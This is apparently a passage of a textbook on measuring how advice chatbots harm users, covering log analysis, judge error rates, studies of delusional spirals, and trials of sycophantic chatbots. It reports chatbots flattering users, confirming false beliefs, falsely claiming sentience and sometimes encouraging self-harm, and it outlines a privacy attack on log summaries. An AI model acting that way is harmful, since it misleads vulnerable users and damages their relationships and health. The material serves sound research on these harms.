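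Clinicians' ratings cannot show on their own whether simulated users talk like real ones. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study gave the simulated messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism, but *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the suicide-risk test of that name, warns that such ratings have no agreed standard of comparison. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people tend to be more direct with a chatbot. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded right, but no teenagers were asked to judge.

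Once some users agree to share their conversations, the company behind the invented chatbot could make a better check by comparing real and simulated users on message length, how early they mention a diagnosis, and how often they push back after a refusal. If real users take six turns to mention that they have stopped their medication and simulated users say so in the first message, the company should rewrite the profiles and run the test again.

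## Measuring harm in real conversations

Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot might harm someone vulnerable, but measuring how often it does so requires the company's records of real conversations. A popular chatbot has more conversations than any team could read, and users confide things they would not want a stranger to see. Companies have therefore started using language models to analyze these records and report only totals and general patterns.

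### How software reads the logs

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. For the invented advice chatbot, an analyst might see "users ask whether to stop an antidepressant that makes them tired" and the number of conversations in that cluster, but not the conversations themselves.

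Anthropic instructs both models to omit private details, discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and uses a final model to remove any summary that could still identify someone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters. They also ran the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

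Clustering can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam. Clustering is less useful for counting a known harm, because the harm may occur in conversations on many topics, which fall into different clusters. To count it, analysts use an automated judge that gives every conversation a severity level. Good judges are expensive to run on millions of conversations, so a cheaper model usually first screens out clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet.

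### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues followed all of these steps in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out 93% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the other 110,233.

The study examines situational disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The judge rated each conversation's potential to cause each of these three distortions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

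| Distortion of | Example | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms that relatives are spying on the user | 7,200 conversations (0.48%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The chatbot declares who is in the wrong, and the user accepts the verdict | 7,883 (0.53%) | None found |
| Actions | The chatbot writes every message to a love interest, and the user sends them unchanged | 13,172 (0.88%) | 0.018% |

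Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

The judge also rated four amplifying factors, which do not disempower anyone by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Distortion was generally more common where these factors were more severe. Some of that link may come from the method, since the same judge rated both from the same text, and an alarming conversation could easily get high ratings for everything.

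About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the overall averages understate the rate for a product that people use for advice. If the invented chatbot and its users resembled Claude and its users, 5,000 to 8,000 of its 100,000 daily conversations about health and relationships would have this potential.

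The cluster summaries suggest how the distortions arise. Claude seldom invented false information. More often it agreed with a belief the user already held, and the user built on its answer and asked for more confirmation. Distortions of beliefs usually got worse as a conversation went on, while distortions of values and actions mostly stayed at the same level. These patterns are less precise than the rates because Sharma and colleagues had a model label the summaries rather than the conversations.

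#### Potential and realised harm

A rating of potential describes what a conversation could lead to. Sharma and colleagues counted a distortion as realised only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found realised distortion of beliefs in about 720 conversations and of actions in about 270. Users in the second group said of their messages that "it wasn't me", and several had damaged a relationship.

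Most people who regret a chatbot's advice will not go back to tell it, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are likely to be a lower bound. But the judge's mistakes could make the figures too high, and they had only a handful of real examples to test how well it detects realised harm. Some users would also have acted the same way without the chatbot.

#### What users liked

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief were also more popular than average, which makes sense if the user still believed it. Those with realised distortion of actions were less popular than average, probably because many of the users had regrets.

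OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that training a model on such ratings can make it sycophantic. Still, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and picked the highest-scoring reply to each. This did not much change how often replies were disempowering, so training with that preference model would probably not fix the problem.

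#### Why the rise has no established cause

The same rated conversations, which run from late 2024 to late 2025, show a rise in moderate and severe potential, with the sharpest increase around June 2025. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 just before then probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because rates climbed over several months and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those topics.

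The share of rated conversations that were disempowering may have risen because people became more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or because different people started to rate it. A better model could also raise the share by reducing other complaints. If 1,000 ratings include 500 complaints about faulty code and 20 disempowering conversations, halving the complaints raises the disempowering share from 2% to 2.7% without any change in those 20 conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for too short a time to check whether the rise also occurred among users who never rate anything.

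### When most flags are wrong

Rare harms are difficult to count because even a good judge will flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that 0.1% of the invented chatbot's 100,000 daily health and relationship conversations are harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones each day.

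| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 590 flags, or 15%, are correct. A company that used the share of flagged conversations as its rate of harm would report 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

If the company knows how often its judge errs, it can work back to the true rate. A judge's errors distort this rate just as they distort an attack success rate, so the same formula applies, and solving it for the true rate gives

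true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the share of harmful conversations that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In the example, the result is (0.0059 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or about 0.1%.

This formula is accurate only if the FPR is known very precisely. If the company believed that the FPR was 0.55% instead of 0.5%, it would calculate a true rate of 0.04%. With an FPR of 0.6%, the result would be negative. To measure an FPR of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 76,000 harmless conversations.

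It is much easier to have people read the flagged conversations. At a minute each, one person could read all 590 in about ten hours and would find the 90 real cases. Dividing by the TPR then accounts for the cases the judge missed, giving 90 / 0.9 = 100. This method tolerates errors better, since a TPR of 80% would change the answer only to about 113. However, somebody has to read real conversations, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. The company could ask those users for permission, or test the judge on conversations other users have agreed to share, although the judge may make different mistakes on those.

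#### How far this affects the Claude study

Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the judge had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, 1,102 of these would be false alarms. The researchers had one person label 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones. The judge's ratings matched this person's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true rate of severe potential could be well below 0.076%.

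Errors also occur in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model discarded 12% of those rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise. They also report that the judge, which was meant to flag users who submitted to Claude as their master, flagged some who had told Claude to call *them* master.

The higher rates are more reliable. If 8% of conversations were harmful, the judge in the invented example would flag 7,660 conversations out of 100,000, and 94% of those flags would be correct. The difference in rates between conversations about relationships and those about software is therefore better established than any of the rates for severe cases.

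### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) took the opposite approach, examining the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people in this situation. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. One participant became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

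The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The model was mostly GPT-4o where Moore and colleagues could identify it. They read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for labelling single messages. Some codes apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot, such as claiming to have feelings or telling the user that an idea has historic importance. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to score every message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, and they set a higher cut-off for the codes on self-harm and violence.

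At least 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Expressing romantic interest may prolong a conversation, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest.

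Two researchers checked every message the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. Moore and colleagues give both 17% and 33% for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, so the actual rate is unclear.

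The other codes had no such complete check, and the judge applied them too freely. In a random set of 280 message ratings, it flagged 49. Human raters confirmed 19 of these and found 6 more that it had missed, so the judge's count was about twice the true count of 25, even though these behaviours were common in the logs. Two participants account for nearly half of all messages, so a percentage of messages mostly reflects a few people's experiences.

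### What each kind of sample can show

A sample selected for harm cannot show how common that harm is. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so unsurprisingly all 19 participants had them. They also had no comparison group. GPT-4o may have told many contented users that their ideas were historic, in which case grand praise would not distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. Applying the same 28 codes to a random sample of GPT-4o conversations would show whether such praise is more common in harmful ones.

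However, these logs cover people's conversations over a far longer period than a random sample can. One participant had 984 conversations over 583 days. A company that sampled one conversation in a thousand would probably pick up one of them, perhaps a cheerful chat about physics, and could not see the belief growing from month to month. Sharma and colleagues could study only one conversation at a time.

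The outcome is also easier to establish than in a random sample. Journalists had confirmed some of the events that participants described, and one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. In a random sample, a conversation that ends with the user's death may look the same as one in which the user stopped for the night.

A random sample shows how common a pattern is, on which topics it occurs, and whether it also turns up in harmless conversations. The company behind the invented chatbot could take warning signs from the logs of people who were harmed, then count them in a random sample. It could also use the harmed users' logs to estimate how many real cases its judge misses. Estimating this from a random sample would mean searching 99,410 unflagged conversations for ten harmful ones.

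### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known company figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which came out in October of that year.

| Possible sign of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

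The suicide figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so it is broader than the figure for users. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Adding the three numbers would count some users more than once, because the groups overlap.

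OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. It compares detecting such rare messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. If its system wrongly flagged just one ordinary message in 10,000, false alarms could account for that entire estimate. The post gives no error rates, so readers cannot correct the estimate themselves.

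Even accurate figures would measure users' distress, not harm caused by the chatbot. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many people in crisis would write to it even if it had never made anyone feel worse.

For an ethical risk analysis, how often ChatGPT answers these people badly matters more. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for mental-health emergencies and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it does not give the rate in real use before or after the update. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to 1.05%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad answers as the second.

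In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered the report along with the failure named in its title. A count of teenagers in distress would not have revealed that failure, because it does not include what ChatGPT did next. Later company figures can be compared with those from 2025 only if the definitions are the same, and OpenAI expects its methods to keep changing.

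### Who studies the logs, and with whose permission

A company that studies its own product chooses the definitions and the judge, and decides whether to publish the results. In the disempowerment study, one Claude model judged conversations with other Claude models, and automated judges tend to favour their own model's answers. But two of the study's four authors work outside Anthropic, and its finding about user approval is unflattering to the company. The researchers also published their scoring rules, so a rival could apply them to its own logs. These points don't address unpublished studies, but an outside auditor with access to internal records could at least ask what else the company measured.

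Outsiders can rarely run such studies. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a commercial reason to keep usage data private, because competitors would learn about their customers from it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's logs. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, each group got results from about 250,000 conversations. The pilot is real progress, but the groups received summaries and totals instead of the conversations, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) shows that the company chose the groups.

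Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. Until they do, outsiders can use medical records or logs donated by users. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Medical records contain diagnoses, which logs lack, but they leave out people who never see a doctor.

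The people in the logs did not expect to become research subjects, and many had written about very painful experiences. Companies reply that their terms allow this analysis and that no person reads the conversations. Anthropic, for example, tells users that it may publish general findings about how they use its products. But permission given through a privacy policy is weak, because few people read the policy before asking about private matters such as their marriage. The claim that no person reads the conversations is a stronger defense where it is true, but it is not true everywhere. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team whose job was to go through disturbing ChatGPT messages.

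Summaries can also reveal private information about people. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Anthropic's system that they ran themselves, using artificial medical conversations. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a user could learn that user's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic told them it was exploring further protections, and an outside audit during the 2026 pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not consider attackers among the researchers or their acquaintances. They argue for using existing systems that mathematically guarantee privacy.

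Leaving the logs unstudied would also hurt users, because the company behind the invented chatbot would not learn that the chatbot was confirming delusions until somebody complained. The company could run the automated analysis on everyone's conversations, say so plainly on the first screen, and let people opt out. It could then ask for separate permission before a person reads any of them. People in a crisis may refuse this permission more often than others, so the company should compare, using only totals, how often its judge flags conversations from people who agree and from people who refuse.

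## Testing whether people are harmed

Suppose the invented advice chatbot tells 400 people that a partner's late evenings are a classic sign of an affair, and 40 of them then search their partner's phone. The company's logs might record some of those searches, but the company cannot tell from them how many of the 40 people would have searched anyway. If 25 would have, the bad advice caused only 15 of the searches.

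Comparisons between users and non-users have the same problem. For any outcome, such as a loneliness score,

observed difference = effect of the chatbot + difference that would have existed without it.

If the chatbot's daily users average 50 on a loneliness scale and other people average 44, the observed difference is 6 points. But perhaps the daily users would have averaged 49 without the chatbot, because lonely people are more likely to download it. In that case the chatbot's effect is 1 point, but nobody can observe the 49 directly.

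Random assignment avoids this problem because chance determines who talks to which chatbot. Large groups formed by chance are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so the last term in the equation is close to zero. Researchers can measure the effect of the whole product by comparing people given a chatbot with people given none, or isolate the effect of agreeing with users by comparing two versions that differ only in how readily they agree.

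Researchers often report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A d of 0.2 is small, meaning that a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. A trial needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 1,570 in each group for a d of 0.1.

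### What a single conversation can change

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel from their past. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

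After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that version again.

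The participants answered straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

A bigger difficulty is the lack of a neutral version. The gap between the groups could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results are compatible, but criticism may well explain part of the earlier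 effect. Neutrality is also hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

Another pair of experiments shows that people can react differently to similar replies. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among people who talked to the AI, those who had wanted it felt more empathy from it than those who had wanted a person. Automated ratings showed no difference in how empathetic the AI's replies were, so an analyst who read only the transcripts would have missed the difference in how people felt.

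### What a month of use can change

Four longer trials tested repeated use over days or weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people. Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy again, this time over three weeks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested whether it matters that a chatbot knows personal details about the user.

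| Trial | People and length | What chance decided | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | No significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Five levels of friendliness; emotional or political topics; memory on or off | Friendlier versions: more sadness when the week's conversations ended (6 points out of 100), no effect on emotional health |
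| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Sycophantic against neutral: less satisfaction with social life (d = 0.20), no change in time spent with others |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days | No personal details, memory of earlier talks, or answers from a survey | Perceived closeness and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, not with personal details |

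#### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse results on the four outcomes. The researchers randomised the topic and the voice but not how long participants talked, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse than not using it.

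Many people also dropped out or broke the rules. According to Shi and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) remained in the final analysis. The researchers excluded people for reasons such as missing daily tasks or using the chatbot too little. If a topic bored or upset certain people enough that they stopped, the remaining groups would no longer be alike.

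Participants' answers about whom they would choose to talk to about personal matters give some sign of this. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% over the month. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. But the two groups started 11 points apart, a gap that chance would rarely produce if each had about 330 people. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, and the difference in change is large, so personal conversations probably shifted preferences. The researchers asked about preferences and not behaviour, so it is unknown whether participants then confided less in their friends.

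#### Attachment without a benefit

Kirk and colleagues controlled friendliness more precisely than a system prompt can. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it more or less personal, humorous and emotional by set amounts. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, and the friendliest put some people off. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points after 20 conversations. Over the same period, sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased.

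About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern, a rise of about 4 percentage points. They identified the pattern from ratings of sadness and enjoyment, not from a diagnosis, and someone who shows it may have no trouble in daily life.

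The result for emotional health is more reassuring than most findings of "no effect" because the 95% confidence interval was narrow, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A month with a friendly chatbot is therefore unlikely to have much improved or harmed the average participant's emotional health.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than 1,506 people in a separate study who talked to the chatbot only once, while the political group was better off than them. This second comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, but it suggests that the emotional conversations did not help people or harm them.

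#### Small effects on how people see their friends

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version. They also came to see the chatbot as nearly as good a source of advice as their friends and family. The sycophantic version made no significant difference to three of the trial's four primary outcomes, including how well people felt understood by others and how readily they accepted that they might be wrong. Satisfaction was not a primary outcome, so a second trial needs to confirm the difference before anyone relies on it.

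Together, the four trials give fairly good evidence that using a chatbot for a few weeks can change whom people want to talk to, but little evidence that it makes the average adult lonelier or more depressed.

### Trials that found benefits

Some trials found that chatbots helped. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress, and the reduction was still present at a follow-up a week later. The comparison group answered survey questions without talking to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the specific method helped or whether any sympathetic conversation would have done as well.

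The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than students without it, and another in which texting daily with an AI reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow student. The pairs of students in the second study had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage. Both results can be true because the first study compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while the second compared a chatbot with a person.

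Benefits may also fade. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials did not follow people beyond eight weeks, so they provide little evidence either way on whether the benefits last.

### Why a test score may not predict what people do

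A biology trial shows that a model's abilities can be far from what its users achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. They worked on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which might have suggested that people using them would have a large advantage.

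Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The models were also from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. AI may still help novices, but the trial shows that a high score on a written test is not enough to establish that it will.

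The same caution applies to an advice chatbot. Even if the invented chatbot gives the right advice about chest pain on 95% of test questions, its users may leave out the symptom that matters or ignore the advice to call an ambulance.

### What trials miss

#### Rare, severe harms

Trials are too small to detect the harms that worry people most. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot doubles the risk of a first episode of psychosis from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 over some period. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

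Averages can also hide severe harm. If 990 users of a chatbot improve by 0.1 points on a well-being scale and 10 get worse by 10 points, the average change is almost zero. Reporting only that average would make the chatbot look harmless. Researchers should also report how many people in each trial group got much worse.

#### Long use and vulnerable people

None of the four trials of repeated use lasted longer than four weeks, but people who have described serious harm had often used a chatbot for months. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This sadness might have levelled off or kept rising if the trial had continued.

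The trials recruited adults willing to fill in surveys for money. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can learn little about already vulnerable users from a study of the general population. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties more than others, but that finding applies only to people well enough to join and finish a three-week study. Simulated users can stand in for people too ill to enrol, but researchers can't use them to observe effects on health.

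The trials also did not follow the other people in participants' lives, such as a friend waiting for an apology that a participant had decided not to make.

#### Models that change before the results appear

By the time a trial is published, most people have usually moved on to another model. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 and published the results in December. Ibrahim and colleagues, working in early 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

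The results of a trial stay useful for longer if it tests a behaviour rather than a particular product. If sycophancy makes people less willing to apologise, any equally sycophantic model probably has the same effect, so an analyst can measure how sycophantic a new model is instead of repeating the trial. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they rated 100 models for friendliness and found that the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level that had produced the most attachment. This approach assumes that people react to a behaviour in the same way whichever model shows it, and researchers should check that assumption from time to time.

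### The ethics of exposing people to suspected harm

Researchers who suspect that a chatbot harms people have to justify asking people to use it. They usually argue that participants already encounter the same behaviour in commercial products, and that without a trial millions of users will go on encountering it. Cheng and colleagues had good grounds for this argument because their sycophantic version was no more sycophantic than leading products. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they add that they chose fairly minor quarrels to limit distress.

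The defence is weaker when a trial creates risky conversations that people would not otherwise have had. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which a chatbot's agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and paid people to discuss them 12 times. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. The university's ethics board approved the study and the participants consented, but people cannot fully consent to a condition that is hidden from them. The researchers have to hide it because telling participants that a chatbot will flatter them would probably change how they react.

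Researchers can reduce the risk to participants in several ways. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm, and explained the research at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Akbulut and colleagues first tried their chatbots on 119 people, saw that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before the main trial. Afterwards, they told participants which version each had used and let them have their data deleted.

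Protecting participants can make a trial less realistic. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared daily use of Replika with a solitary word task and asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive. This protected their privacy, but one would most expect both comfort and dependence in sensitive conversations.

The company behind the invented chatbot could avoid much of the problem by testing an improvement. It could recruit 2,000 volunteers, give half of them a version that asks about the other person's side of a quarrel, and leave the rest with the current version. Nobody would get a chatbot the company expected to be worse than the one they already had. An independent group could check the results every week and stop the trial if either version seemed to be hurting people. The company would still owe the second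 group an explanation for leaving them with a version it suspected was worse.

### What observational studies and case reports can add

Some harms can never be tested in a randomised trial, because no ethics board should let researchers assign a person with psychosis to a chatbot that confirms delusions. Trials also fail to detect many rare side effects of medicines, which are discovered only when patients report them after a drug is on sale.

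A case report is a detailed account of what happened to one person. It can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it came about, especially when the person's chat logs survive. The evidence against the chatbot is stronger if the symptoms began after the person started using it heavily and eased when they stopped. Even then, one case cannot rule out coincidence, since some people would have become ill at the same time without a chatbot.

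For rare harms, a case-control study is more practical than a trial because it starts with people who already have the illness. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a first episode of psychosis had used a chatbot every day, compared with 30 of 200 similar people without psychosis. The odds of daily use are 2.4 times as high among the patients. The chatbot may have contributed to the psychosis, or people who were becoming ill may have lain awake at night and talked to it more. Dated chat logs could help establish whether the daily use or the illness came first.

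Studies that follow users over time have a similar weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But moving to a new city could produce the same pattern by leaving someone with fewer friends nearby, lower well-being and more time to talk to an AI.

Quasi-experiments compare groups that were not randomly assigned and try to account for differences between them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes one based on social media posts. Users of AI companions said they felt supported and could practise social situations, but the comparison showed increases in several kinds of distressed language. This is a useful warning, although people who post about their chatbot may differ from those who don't.

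Researchers can test for harm more reliably when users don't choose when they switch to a new version of a chatbot. For example, if an update reaches iPhone users two weeks before everyone else, researchers could compare how calls to a crisis line change in each group over those two weeks. The company could strengthen the comparison at almost no cost by choosing at random who gets the update first.

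## From findings to a decision

The findings about the invented advice chatbot might include the rate of bad medical advice in a random sample, a red-team transcript in which the chatbot helps a jealous husband, and a trial that found no effect on loneliness. The company cannot fix everything at once, so somebody has to compare the findings and decide what to do about the product.

### What makes one risk bigger than another

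The size of a risk depends first on how many people are exposed to it and how likely each of them is to be hurt. For a harm that comes from bad replies,

people harmed = people exposed × share who get a bad reply × share of those who are hurt by it.

Suppose 10,000 people a day ask the chatbot how much of a common medicine to take. It recommends too high a dose to 1% of them, and one in 50 of those people takes that dose and falls ill, so there are two illnesses a day. Evaluators can estimate the 1% from a sample of conversations, but the one in 50 is often little more than a guess.

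Severity matters too, since two cases of liver failure a day are far worse than two upset stomachs. Reversibility also matters. A user who gets no answer can ask a pharmacist, but nobody can undo liver failure or erase a husband's knowledge that his wife read his messages. If the severity score already includes reversibility, the analyst should not score it separately. Reversibility also affects the timing of a decision, because a company can correct reversible harms after releasing a product.

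The formula counts every victim equally, so it doesn't show who bears the harm. Unlike a user, the husband neither chose the product nor benefits from it. The same total can also come from harming many people once or a few ill people repeatedly. The analyst should therefore report the harm to each group as well as the total.

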